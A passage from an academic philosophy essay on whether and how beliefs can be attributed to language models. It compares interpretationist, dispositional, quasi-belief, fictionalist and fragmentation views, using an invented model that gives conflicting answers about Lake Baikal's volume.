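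Another of Davidson's examples is harder to fit to the comparison. A speaker regularly calls emeralds "blue". We can take her to mean green by "blue" and to be right about emeralds, or to mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson thought that no fact decides between these interpretations, although she has different beliefs under each. We could likewise interpret the Baikal model as taking "holds more water" in the true/false item to be about surface area. "False" would then be the right answer, because the Great Lakes cover about 244,000 square kilometres and Baikal about 32,000.

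This rival interpretation is easy to test. Lake Tanganyika holds several times as much water as Lake Victoria but covers only about half the area. If the model has accurate beliefs about both facts and uses "holds more water" to mean "covers a larger area", it should mark "Lake Tanganyika holds more water than Lake Victoria" as false. Many interpretations that seem to fit a speaker equally well, but differ over what she means and believes, will stop fitting equally well once the interpreter looks at more of her sentences.

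### Brown, Jones and Ella

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett calls the temperature comparison "a flawed analogy" and offers another, in which Brown and Jones both interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about the general shape of her beliefs and desires but not about every detail, so their predictions sometimes differ. In the most dramatic case, Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Over the years, each is right in some of these disagreements and attributes his own failures to noise. If there is no pattern in who is right, neither can use the other's successes to improve his interpretation.

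The model from the discussion of real patterns, which answered 1,000 yes/no questions, provides a numerical example. Suppose Brown and Jones each write down a 100-bit set of beliefs that predicts 950 of the answers. They miss the same 40 answers, and each also misses 10 that the other gets right. Each needs about 386 bits to describe the whole record, including his exceptions, so by Dennett's test the two patterns are equally real. Yet Brown and Jones make opposite predictions on 20 questions, and no conversion rule will remove the disagreement.

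A third interpreter might keep what Brown and Jones agree on and attribute no belief about the 20 disputed questions. She would need about 361 bits, plus the bits needed to specify those questions. If the questions form an obvious group, such as all the questions about lakes, her description may be the shortest, in which case the model would definitely lack beliefs about lakes. If the questions have nothing in common, specifying them takes far more than the 25 bits she saved, so Brown's and Jones's descriptions remain tied for shortest.

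Dennett accepts that a closer look would settle the matter, and that the evidence in the last seconds before Ella acts would favour Brown. But he says that anyone who relies on such details has stopped interpreting her and started predicting her from how her body works. Equally detailed evidence would also have been available just before each of Brown's own failures. Dennett still thinks that some interpretations are wrong, such as one that insists Ella took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil and then needs a further story to explain why she did.

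If the scoring is imprecise, two interpretations can be rivals with neither better overall, even if exact ties are very rare. Lederman and Mahowald's three measures of a good explanation (accuracy, power and tractability) have no common unit, so one interpretation can be a little more accurate and another a little easier to use without either being better overall. Making one of them slightly more accurate wouldn't change that.

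Dennett considered the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations of a person "practically negligible." We can't assume the same for language models, because it is much less clear which desires to attribute to them.

### A refused bet

Some apparent ties between interpretations only reflect gaps in the evidence. Smolin and Wilder describe a model that calls an event 60% likely but declines a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Such a bet might win 2 points if the event occurs and lose 1 if it doesn't. If the model put the chance at 60% and valued all points equally, it would expect to gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points and would accept.

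One explanation is that the model's credence, or degree of belief, is only 25% and the stated 60% is a habit of speech. With equal weight on gains and losses, the bet is then worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25. Another explanation is that its credence is 60% but it weighs losses four times as heavily as gains, which makes the bet worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. In general, a model with credence p that multiplies losses by a weight w will decline whenever 2p is less than w(1 − p). Even a credence of 99% fits the refusal if w is above 198.

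Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before they would act when the choice was framed as a bet. They note that one could rationalise this as risk aversion, and they take no stand on whether it is rational. Their method uses the model's stated probabilities to fix the numerical scale of its inferred belief, so a general reluctance to bet appears as a higher threshold for betting rather than a lower degree of belief. The data don't require this convention, though it is a sensible one.

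The researcher might first try to separate the two explanations by raising the prize. The model with a credence of 25% should accept the bet once the prize exceeds 3 points, and the loss-averse model should accept once it exceeds about 2.67, so a prize between those values, such as 2.8 points, would separate them. But if the loss-averse model weighted losses 4.5 times instead of four, both thresholds would be exactly 3. The two explanations would then predict the same choice for every bet on the event, whatever the prize or loss.

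A bet against the event would help distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose the model wins 2 points if the event does not occur and loses 1 if it does. If its credence is 25% and it weights gains and losses equally, the bet is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25, and the model should accept. If its credence is 60% and it weights losses 4.5 times as heavily as gains, the bet is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 4.5 = −1.9, and the model should decline. Better still, the researcher could remove the losses and let the model choose between 2 points if the event occurs and 2 points if it doesn't. A model that thinks the event 60% likely should take the first option, and one that thinks it 25% likely should take the second.

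After the original refusal, there was still a fact about which interpretation was correct, because the model was already disposed to choose one way or the other. The researcher lacked evidence of that disposition because they hadn't looked for it. Showing indeterminacy requires showing that the interpretations would fit equally well given all the model's dispositions, including those that nobody has tested.

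One rival interpretation does fit the choices in all of these bets. On this interpretation, the model's credence is 60% and it has no special dislike of losing, but points are worth 4.5 times as much to it if the event does not occur. Its choices depend only on probability multiplied by value, and 0.4 × 4.5 is three times 0.6, just as 0.75 is three times 0.25. In every bet for points on this event, it will therefore choose exactly as a model would if it had a credence of 25% and valued points equally either way. Similarly, someone who insures herself against losing her job may think the loss unlikely but know that she would need the money more if it happened.

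Yamin and colleagues face a related limit. Their test lets a model's values depend on its action and on the patient's true condition, but not on the evidence it has seen. If values could vary with the evidence, some set of preferences would fit any decisions, even if the model had no beliefs about the patient. They say that behaviour cannot distinguish an agent whose preferences track the patient's condition in this way from an agent with beliefs about it, and they choose to count whatever does the tracking as belief. This is a choice about how to describe the model, though one that is hard to object to.

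An interpretationist can still appeal to charity to exclude strange values. Pautz (2021) gives the example of Sally, an early human without a language, who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. We could say that she believes a tomato is there and wants to eat it, or that she believes a chunk of mud is there and wants to eat mud. Both interpretations make sense of her reaching out, but only the first gives her a belief that is reasonable given what she sees. Similarly, it is hard to think of a reason for a model to value a point more if a Siberian lake is small. Two interpretations that fit the behavior equally well are therefore tied only if both are also reasonable.

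### Simplicity and natural contents

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity alone does not help us choose between rival interpretations. They consider an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation, and who wants to divide this behaviour into what the person wants and a "planner", the process that turns wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's mistakes and biases. They prove that any set of wants fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

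A preference for simplicity doesn't rule out silly ways of dividing a person's behavior into what she wants and how well she pursues it, because some of them are among the simplest. In one, she wants only to do exactly what she does, and is perfect at it. For any sensible division, there is also one of about the same complexity in which she wants the opposite of everything we thought and is systematically bad at getting it. The complexity is similar because the only change is two added reversals that cancel out.

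The same trick works with beliefs. We can interpret a model that keeps saying the French capital is Paris as believing it is Lyon, provided we also attribute an extra desire to the model. We need to add little more to suppose that the model disbelieves everything it says and always acts against its beliefs. That interpretation is absurd for some reason other than its complexity.

Some beliefs could still be determinate despite this result. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or how they go wrong, and interpretationists already have such assumptions in the principle of charity. The result does show that charity rules out most of the absurd rivals, while simplicity rules out very few. How simple an interpretation is also depends on the language we describe it in, since we could design a language that gives any chosen interpretation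 the shortest description.

Lewis's answer to rigged languages was that some properties are more natural than others, and that we should prefer interpretations on which people think about the natural ones. The standard example is "grue", which applies to green things before a certain time and to blue things afterwards. Everything a speaker has said about green things so far fits the hypothesis that she was talking about grue things, but green is the more natural property. Someone could similarly interpret the Baikal model as using an invented relation that means "holds more" in open questions and "holds less" in true/false items. This would make the model consistent, but Lewis's rule gives us a reason to reject the interpretation.

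Favoring natural contents can't break the ties that matter here, however. "Baikal holds more" and "the Great Lakes hold more" contain the same relation in opposite directions, and a credence of 25% is no less natural than one of 60%. In his 1974 paper, Lewis doubted that radically different interpretations could ever satisfy all of his constraints perfectly, and said that if they did, we must have overlooked a constraint. This is only a hope until someone identifies the missing constraint.

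### What a model determinately believes

Even if ties occur, a system can still have determinate beliefs. It determinately believes something if the attribution is true on every admissible interpretation, and determinately lacks the belief if the attribution is false on all of them. If the admissible interpretations disagree, it is indeterminate whether the system has the belief. Philosophers treat vague words in the same way: a man is determinately bald if he is bald wherever we might reasonably draw the line. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, considers this kind of treatment for what our words refer to.

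Suppose that after all possible tests, the admissible interpretations of a model put its credence in an event anywhere from 25% to 60%. Then the model determinately thinks the event has at least a 25% chance, but it is indeterminate whether it thinks the event is more likely than not. An either-or claim about the model can also be determinately true when neither half is. If some admissible interpretations give the model a low credence and the others instead give it a strong dislike of losing, then it determinately has one or the other, but there is no fact about which.

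An interpreter should not just pick a side when two interpretations fit equally well, as Byrne explains in *Interpretivism*. Imagine two physically identical people in identical surroundings. If interpreters may pick, one interpreter could say that the first person believes something and the second does not, although nothing about them differs. The right verdict is that, for both people, it is indeterminate whether they believe it. For people this is a thought experiment, but developers run many copies of the same model, and anyone can give two of them the same text. Researchers who picked a side separately for each copy could report a difference in belief where there was none.

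### Belief relative to an attributor

Curry, by contrast, thinks that interpreters who disagree can both be right. He describes a Catholic parishioner who goes to mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but who tells her Bible study group that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". The priest says she believes in the resurrection, and the deacon says she doesn't. They agree about everything she thinks, feels, does and is disposed to do, but the priest counts thoughtful participation in the life of the Church as the surest sign of belief, while the deacon takes her at her word. On Curry's view, she believes relative to the priest's idea of what believing in the resurrection involves, but not relative to the deacon's.

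Curry also calls the case of the priest and the deacon indeterminacy, since no single answer holds for everyone, but it differs greatly from the case of Brown and Jones. Brown and Jones make different predictions, and if they are tied, neither has the truth about Ella. The priest and the deacon make the same predictions, and each has a truth about the parishioner. They are looking at different patterns in her life, not using two scales for one quantity. Curry compares them with a man and a bear who see the same raspberry as different shades of red, without either misperceiving it.

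Two researchers who have seen all the same results can still disagree about what a language model believes. One may think it believes what it says when nobody has suggested an answer, and the other that it believes whatever it relies on when something is at stake. It may be pointless to ask which of them is right about the model. They can still ask which notion of belief is more useful for a given purpose, which Curry treats as a separate question.

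The view makes it hard to be wrong about what others believe. On Byrne's version of interpretationism, anyone who disagrees with an ideal interpreter is mistaken, whereas for Curry, people attributing a belief are mistaken only if they misjudge the believer's dispositions or how well these match their own idea of the belief. Curry thinks this rarely matters in practice, because people grow up under strong social pressure to attribute beliefs in similar ways and to behave in ways that make the attributions easy. Such pressure has had little time to settle how we attribute beliefs to language models, so we should expect more variation there than he finds among parishioners. Researchers can deal with much of this variation by saying what they count as belief. Even if they agree on that, two interpretations could still fit equally well, so belief could be indeterminate as well as relative to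 the attributor.

### The Baikal model

The Baikal model's stated probability of 70% conflicts with its refusal to bet. This isn't a real tie between interpretations, because the researcher can settle it by offering the model a choice with no possible loss, between 10 points if Baikal holds more water and 10 points if the Great Lakes do.

The model's open answer conflicts with its true/false and multiple-choice answers, and the two belief assignments could be truly tied. If the model uses the correct volumes in every later task, the pro-Baikal assignment fits better. But suppose the later results split in the same way as the first ones. Whenever the model produces a comparison itself, it favours Baikal and draws the right consequences, for instance by putting Baikal first in a ranking it writes. Whenever it judges a comparison someone else supplies, it favours the Great Lakes and defends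 that verdict. Each assignment then fits about half of the results well, and an interpreter who adopts it has to dismiss the rest as noise.

Baikal does hold more water, but that doesn't break this tie, because charity allows for errors that are easy to explain. A model trained on human writing could easily come to think that five famous lakes hold more water than one in Siberia.

If the results split like this and no other interpretation does better, there is no fact about whether the model believes that Baikal holds more. The model still determinately believes that Baikal is a lake. If neither belief about the volumes helps to predict anything beyond the original answers, the best interpretation attributes neither, and the model determinately lacks both. The researcher can't tell from the five answers alone whether she is missing a fact about what the model believes or there is no such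 fact.

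## Deflationary views: in-between belief, quasi-belief and fiction

Interpretationism holds that a system really has beliefs if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. Philosophers who doubt this may still find it useful to talk about what a model believes, provided the talk commits them to less. They can allow that a system may partly have a belief, use a substitute word such as "quasi-belief" that doesn't imply real belief, or treat conversation with the model as make-believe. These options have different consequences for a model whose answers conflict.

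### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Suppose someone believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. She will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel holds that having the belief is nothing more than having a pattern of dispositions like this. The dispositions concern what she would do, what she would infer or decide, and what she would consciously experience. They allow for exceptions, such as keeping quiet to spare the feelings of a friend in new dungarees or wearing a pair to put off a suitor.

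Schwitzgebel calls his view superficialism because whether someone has a belief depends only on facts near the surface, among which he includes conscious experience. Neurons and the low-level organisation of the mind matter only because they support the pattern of dispositions. Interpretationism is also superficialist by this definition, but it looks for the best overall explanation of what a system does. Schwitzgebel instead compares the system's dispositions with those of a typical believer, much as we decide whether someone is an extravert.

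One of Schwitzgebel's arguments starts from why we care what people believe. Imagine that Trina believes dungarees are hideous, while Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different inner architecture, so that strictly he "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan share. It would be more useful than the other two because we could apply it to new acquaintances without knowing their inner architecture, and Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" already is that word. This is a good reason to have a superficial concept of belief, but a weaker reason to have only that one, because knowing someone's inner architecture might help us predict where their dispositions will stop fitting the pattern.

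A belief, like any pattern, can be partly present. A man might sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but react as if they were not in unguarded moments. If his dispositions are mixed enough, it is wrong to say flatly either that he believes in this equality or that he doesn't. He is an in-between case, and once we have described how he speaks, feels and reacts, there is no further question about what he really believes. In-between belief differs from a tie between interpretations because it requires only one belief, which the person's dispositions only partly match.

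### Belief without consciousness

Language models are awkward for Schwitzgebel's view because they may have no conscious experiences. He thinks that an entity without any could be an in-between believer at best. A model that isn't conscious would then not fully believe even that Paris is the capital of France, however consistent its answers. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes "wide" dispositionalism, which counts dispositions to have experiences, from "narrow" dispositionalism, which leaves them out. Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus defended the narrow kind.

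To talk about models without settling whether they are conscious, Schwitzgebel introduces a new concept, belief*, which disregards experience. A model has a belief* that P, where P is some statement, if:

- it consistently gives P as its answer when someone asks about P directly;
- it often brings in P when P bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P or professes ignorance about it, and rarely denies what obviously follows from P and its other beliefs*;
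- it commonly draws the obvious consequences of P when they matter to what it is writing;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P.

When he first proposed the concept, in *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023), he tried two questions on GPT-4. Asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table (cobalt, element 27), GPT-4 first answered iron, element 26, then switched without explanation to technetium, element 43. Its answers about the capital of France were much steadier. It contradicted him when he suggested that the capital was Nice, and it relied on Paris being the capital when recommending places for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. He concluded that GPT-4 had no belief* about the element but perhaps had one about Paris.

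In March 2025 he got a similarly inconsistent answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It answered iron and gave iron's atomic number as 27, but later in the same reply it listed iron as 26 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Newer models are more consistent. Smolin and Wilder conclude that viewing early models as having beliefs was not necessarily productive, but that highly capable models are coherent enough for such descriptions to predict their behaviour well. Models therefore probably have many more beliefs* than they did in 2023, but there is still no sharp line where their beliefs* stop. Schwitzgebel doesn't want a sharp line, and recommends attributing a belief* whenever the match is good enough for the purpose at hand.

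Schwitzgebel also expects people to start saying "believe" instead of "believe*". If someone secretly moves a patient's pills and a nursing robot goes to the old drawer to fetch them, it will be natural to say that the robot thinks the pills are still there. Eventually "believe" may come to mean what "believe*" means now. Chris Jenson, a commenter on the 2023 post, worried that some people would then treat models as conscious too early. Schwitzgebel accepts that we would need other words for arguing about consciousness.

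### Are beliefs real?

Posłajko's *Defending Minimal Non-Realism* replies to critics of his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024). He is an antirealist about beliefs, but he thinks that they exist and that people often attribute them correctly. He denies that they are a natural kind, a category whose members share many properties beyond the one that defines it. Predators seem to be a natural kind, but valves are not, because they have little in common beyond what defines them. Posłajko thinks the same is true of people who share a belief. He also thinks that ordinary people attribute a belief because of what someone says and does, and then mistakenly assume that a stored inner state causes that behavior.

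Schwitzgebel suspects that the ordinary concept of belief is more mixed than that. People do say that someone acted "because" she believed something, but they also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is only a disposition. He regards belief as real enough even if it isn't a natural kind. He adds that antirealists should welcome belief*, since on their view we are free to change the concept in whatever way is useful. Other critics made the same point about "because". Posłajko answers that the causal reading is simpler, since it gives the word the same role in psychology as elsewhere. He admits that his claim about ordinary people is tentative and that evidence could refute it.

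The two disagree mainly about how ordinary people think, which makes little difference to what we should say about a model. But if Posłajko is right that we habitually infer inner causes, that habit would help explain why the realist assumption seems so natural. We see an answer and suppose that a stored belief produced it. When a second answer conflicts with the first, we ask which one matches the stored belief.

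His claim that attributing a belief predicts very little is a more serious challenge to interpretationists. In an example he borrows from Crispin Wright, someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to swim if she dislikes cold water, or happily go in if she likes it. Perhaps we can expect only that she will say it is cold. But interpretationists never proposed to predict behaviour from single beliefs. Once we know whether she likes cold water, her belief helps predict whether she will swim.

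### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers proposes quasi-interpretivism, which keeps the interpretationist's method but drops the claim that it finds real beliefs. By his definition, quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a system quasi-believes something if a suitable method of interpreting its behaviour would attribute that belief to it. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. Interpretationists use this condition to define belief itself. Chalmers notes that most philosophers don't think the condition is enough for belief, but they can accept his definition because it only stipulates the meaning of a new word.

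The definition leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief and whether the system has any mental states. In a lecture with the same title, Chalmers (2026) argued that the models we talk to are "at least" quasi-agents, which allows that they may be more. He also points out that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat occupies a certain space. DeVita used a robot vacuum cleaner to object to interpretationism, but the objection fails against this definition because having a quasi-belief doesn't require having a mind.

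Quasi-interpretivism provides no way to choose between equally good interpretations, so quasi-beliefs can be indeterminate too. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough to have a great many quasi-beliefs, though on some subjects they are too inconsistent to have any.

### Does the prefix only postpone the question?

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* objects that the term "quasi-belief" just avoids the hard question, since philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model's quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. The term does avoid that question, but many others can be answered without settling it. Suppose a user wants to know why her AI assistant booked a train for Friday when her meeting is on Thursday. It can be enough for her to learn that the assistant quasi-believed the meeting was on Friday. She then knows what to correct and can predict that the assistant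 will then rebook, whatever real belief turns out to be.

Consciousness is harder to set aside. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, treats finding quasi-beliefs as only a starting point for anyone who thinks real mental states need more than the right behaviour. It adds that imitation is a rival explanation for a model's behaviour but not for an animal's. An animal that acts as if it is in pain didn't learn to do so by imitating creatures in pain, whereas a model is trained largely to reproduce what people write.

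Without an agreed word, researchers can have trouble starting a discussion. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, imagines a speaker trying to present a study of how models make medical decisions. The audience objects to "beliefs", so the speaker tries "subjective distributions", then "belief-like representation", "risk representations" and "pseudo-probability vectors". The audience objects to each substitute until time runs out. Chalmers's term would have helped with the complaint that the speaker was assuming a conscious subject, because its definition rules that assumption out, but not with a complaint that the models' answers were too inconsistent to interpret.

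*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* raises a second objection, this one about consistency. If a user tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once, and a state that a single prompt can reverse hardly seems psychological. This example is weak, since an actor's apparent opinions also change with the part. The objection is stronger when only the query format changes. Suppose a model that hasn't been asked to play a role gives one answer to an open question and the opposite answer to a true/false item. Attributing either answer to it as a quasi-belief will predict the other badly. But Chalmers's definition doesn't force us to attribute either, because a system has a quasi-belief only if its behaviour fits the attribution, whatever is inside it.

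### Talking to a character

Mallory's (2023) *Fictionalism about Chatbots* starts from a puzzle about meaning. According to the main theories, words have meaning because speakers intend to communicate something, follow social conventions, or stand in the right causal relations to what they are talking about. Chatbots seem to do none of these things, so their output should be meaningless. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and is told "Ouagadougou" learns what the capital is.

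Mallory's solution uses Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. When children play that the floor is lava, the carpet is a prop, and facts about the carpet determine what they should imagine. An object can be a prop even if nobody made it for that purpose. For example, if the actor playing Brutus pulls out a banana, the audience can still imagine that he stabs Caesar with a dagger. For Mallory, a chatbot's text is also a prop. The text is literally meaningless, but the user imagines that a character has asserted something with it.

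Mallory applies this to a story about ELIZA, the scripted chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum created in the 1960s. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but she still asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum worried that programs like his could produce delusions in normal people. Mallory replies that if the secretary had really taken ELIZA for a person, she would presumably have thought she was meeting a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. He finds it more plausible that she was absorbed in a fiction, like someone who cries at a play.

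People can also use make-believe to learn about the world. If a friend says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine a boot and learn where the town is. Mallory thinks we use pocket calculators in a similar way. We treat the marks on the screen as answers to our questions, and we can trust them because they reliably match the correct answers. How far we should trust a chatbot similarly depends on its design and training data.

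Strictly speaking, Mallory's theory is about what chatbots' words mean, and he allows that a neural network may contain representations with content. But he sees no need to assume that a language model has one canonical interpretation. A historical linguist might use a model to study the meanings of words, and someone else might use the same model to study the period its training text came from. He also limits the theory to the chatbots that existed when he wrote.

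*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* objects that a language model responds to our words, whereas Frodo, the hobbit in Tolkien's novels, cannot respond to a reader. It concludes that the model is better called a virtual entity, which is as real as everyday things but in a different way. Mallory can agree that the software is real and responds to us, because he says that only the character is fictional, as in a computer game.

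A more serious problem is that pretending something is true doesn't make it false. A doctor can play at being a doctor with her children. Mallory asks us to choose between mass delusion and make-believe, but users might be right that the chatbot is asserting things. He rules this out by relying on the theories of meaning he began with. Lederman and Mahowald used one of those theories to argue in the other direction, that because a name invented by a model seems to refer, the model may have intentions. Fictionalism also has little to offer when a model carries out a long task with nobody reading along, because nobody is playing a game with it. We still want to know why it opens one file rather than another.

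### Do models lack beliefs altogether?

Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see models as more human than they are. He recommends repeatedly stepping back to recall how the systems work. This advice fits most of these views. We can follow it and still use the words, unless knowing how a model works shows that it has no beliefs.

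*Deflating Deflationism* defends the literal use of some of these words. It defines deflationism as the claim that no attribution of mental states to models is accurate or appropriate, which goes further than Schwitzgebel or Chalmers. One argument for deflationism is that next-token prediction fully explains a model's output and leaves nothing for beliefs to explain. This argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. They may not compete, since brain activity also explains what people do and most of us don't conclude that people lack beliefs. Continuing "2 + 2 =" correctly can likewise be both prediction and arithmetic. The explanation without beliefs isn't clearly better either, because "it predicts the next token" is true of every output and so doesn't tell us which one to expect. *Deflating Deflationism* accepts that the argument is stronger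 against models' reports of conscious experience, because training on human reports may explain those completely.

The other argument it considers bears directly on format disagreement. According to this argument, a model with an ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so failures on slightly altered tasks suggest that it never had the ability. *Deflating Deflationism* replies that such failures can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens instead of as letters. People make similar mistakes when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and many answer "two" without noticing that the question should name Noah.

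These examples are good evidence that a system can have a belief or an ability and fail to show it. They are weaker support for crediting a model with one particular belief when its answers conflict. We are confident people know the ark was Noah's because they get it right in most other settings and we can explain why the question misleads them. If they named Moses in half of those settings, we would be much less sure.

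*Deflating Deflationism* adds that we can't say how much deviation from human behaviour is too much until we know which features of human belief are essential to it. People often feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs, but that discomfort may accompany human belief without being essential to belief. One could say the same about the conscious experiences that Schwitzgebel includes in his account of belief. He answers that when we ask what a friend thinks of our new boyfriend's dungarees, we want to know what she feels as well as what she will say. That shows why experience matters when we ask about a friend's beliefs, but it is less clear that it matters when we ask what a model believes about a lake.

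### The Baikal model

The Baikal model has no belief* that Baikal holds more water than the Great Lakes, because it marks that statement as false. It also has no belief* that the Great Lakes hold more, because it favours Baikal when asked an open question. On Schwitzgebel's view it is an in-between case, with some of the dispositions that go with each belief. He thinks the question of whether it believes Baikal holds more need not have a yes-or-no answer. He doesn't deny that models can have beliefs*, and this one clearly believes* that Baikal is a lake. Someone who will only ask it open questions might also reasonably say, for that purpose, that it believes* Baikal holds more.

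If further tests left the two interpretations tied, an interpretationist would say there is no fact about which belief the model has. Schwitzgebel could say the model is definitely in an in-between state of belief.

Quasi-interpretivism reaches the same conclusions as interpretationism, but about quasi-beliefs. The model quasi-believes that Baikal is a lake. Whether it has a quasi-belief about the volumes depends on how it would behave in further tests, and a tie would make this indeterminate. Chalmers's definition leaves open whether the model really believes anything, even that Baikal is a lake.

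For Mallory, the user who asks the open question should imagine a character who asserts that Baikal holds more, and the user who presents the true/false item should imagine one who denies it. Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another, and there is no fact about where Watson was wounded. According to fictionalism, none of the model's answers literally expresses a belief, not even its answers that Baikal is a lake. The researcher can still learn from the conflict that she shouldn't rely on this model to compare the two volumes, just as she shouldn't rely on a calculator that gives a different total when she enters the same numbers in another order.

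## Fragmentation: information available for some questions and not others

On Schwitzgebel's account, a model that gives conflicting answers has some of a believer's dispositions and lacks others. Fragmentation is a view about how such dispositions are arranged, on which a believer's information is divided into parts that guide behaviour in different circumstances. To fully describe what someone believes, we therefore also have to describe when each part is in use.

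### Two maps of Princeton

David Lewis gave the best-known example, from his own life, in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how such a person might behave. When someone asks him which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. In both places he says that the street and the railway are parallel.

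Egan argues that putting all three beliefs into a single inconsistent set gets Lewis's behaviour wrong. It's hard to imagine how anyone would act on an impossible map of Princeton, but at any moment Lewis acts like someone with a consistent map. Which map depends on where he is. On one, both the street and the railway run east–west, and on the other both run north–south. The belief that they are parallel is on both maps, so he acts on it everywhere. Lewis concluded that his beliefs appeared "now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

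Robert Stalnaker reached a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984) while working on a problem about logical consequence. He represented a belief state as a set of possible worlds, the ways things might be that the believer has not ruled out. A person believes whatever is true in all of those worlds. Anything that follows from her beliefs is also true in all of them, so on this account she believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, including theorems she has never considered. As *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains, Stalnaker's solution was that a person can be in several stable belief states at once, each of which shows up in different kinds of situation. If she believes one premise of an argument in one state and the other premise in another, she may never draw the conclusion.

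### Jack and his neighbour

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) turn this idea into a method. They start from the reverse phone books that hackers prized in the early 1980s, which listed subscribers by number instead of by name. A reverse phone book contains the same information as an ordinary one, but a hacker who had only a number could use it to find the name at once, which would have taken hours with an ordinary book.

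Elga and Rayo's main example is Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H, but if asked who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with her name. They describe him with an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition (a choice situation, such as being asked a certain question) with the information he can use in it.

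| Elicitation condition | Information Jack can use |
| --- | --- |
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is called Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives him an apartment and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

To predict what Jack will do, we find the row for his present situation. He should do whatever would satisfy his desires if the information on that row were true. So he can direct a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but he can't call out her name at the door of 23-H. Elga and Rayo prefer a version with degrees of belief, in which each condition c has its own probability function P_c. A rational agent in condition c chooses the action a that maximises expected utility calculated with that function, Σ P_c(s)U(a, s).

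Jack can complete "The person in apartment ___ is called Beatrice Ogden" but not "The person in apartment 23-H is called ___". If we say he believes that the person in 23-H is called Beatrice Ogden, we wrongly predict that he can complete both sentences. If we say he doesn't believe it, we wrongly predict that he can complete neither.

We could say that Jack believes it with respect to one question and not the other, but that only restates the access table. We could instead say that he has no belief until he hears her name, and then quickly acquires one. Elga and Rayo ask what it is about Jack beforehand that explains why the apartment number comes to him so easily. If nothing does, this description of his state of mind leaves out his memories. If he has a stored memory that becomes a belief when he recalls it, we still need to specify which questions make him recall it, which is what the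 access table does.

The need for conditions is even clearer when the rows contradict each other. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. She doesn't hesitate in either task, as an unsure witness would. If we said only that she believes the culprit had a beard and also believes he didn't, we couldn't distinguish her from a second witness who does the reverse, picking beardless men out of line-ups and helping to draw bearded ones, and the difference would matter to a detective.

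Elga and Rayo offer only a rough guide, taken from Schwitzgebel, for getting from the table back to ordinary belief. They attribute a belief when the table predicts enough of the dispositions that people associate with it. They reject the simpler rule that someone believes whatever is on at least one row, which is close to what Stalnaker thought. By their guide, Jack might be a case of in-between belief, but the table also specifies when he will have the answer.

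### A table for the Baikal model

The invented model's five answers about Lake Baikal give us this table, with a degree of belief on each row.

| Elicitation condition | Probability that Baikal holds more |
| --- | --- |
| Comparing the volumes in its own words | Above 1/2 |
| Marking the statement true or false | Below 1/2 |
| Choosing the largest volume from a list | Below 1/2 |
| Giving a probability | 0.7 |
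| Deciding on the bet | Below 1/3, if the model cares only about points |

The model is more like the witness than like Jack, because its rows contain conflicting information, not just a gap. The last row is conditional because a dislike of betting could also explain the refusal.

The table becomes useful if we can merge rows, since so far it only restates the five answers. Suppose, as in the earlier case of two tied interpretations, that the model favours Baikal whenever it makes a comparison itself and the Great Lakes whenever it judges someone else's. Two rows would then cover a great deal of behaviour. We could predict that the model will put Baikal first when it writes a ranking of lakes, and that it will mark a pupil wrong for writing that Baikal holds more.

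People can also sometimes recognize an answer they can't produce. Egan describes Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. However, the two-row table doesn't fit all of the Baikal model's behavior. The request for a probability supplies the comparison, so we would expect a figure below 1/2, but the model gives 70%. The researcher can treat this as an exception or add a third row.

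### The reversal curse

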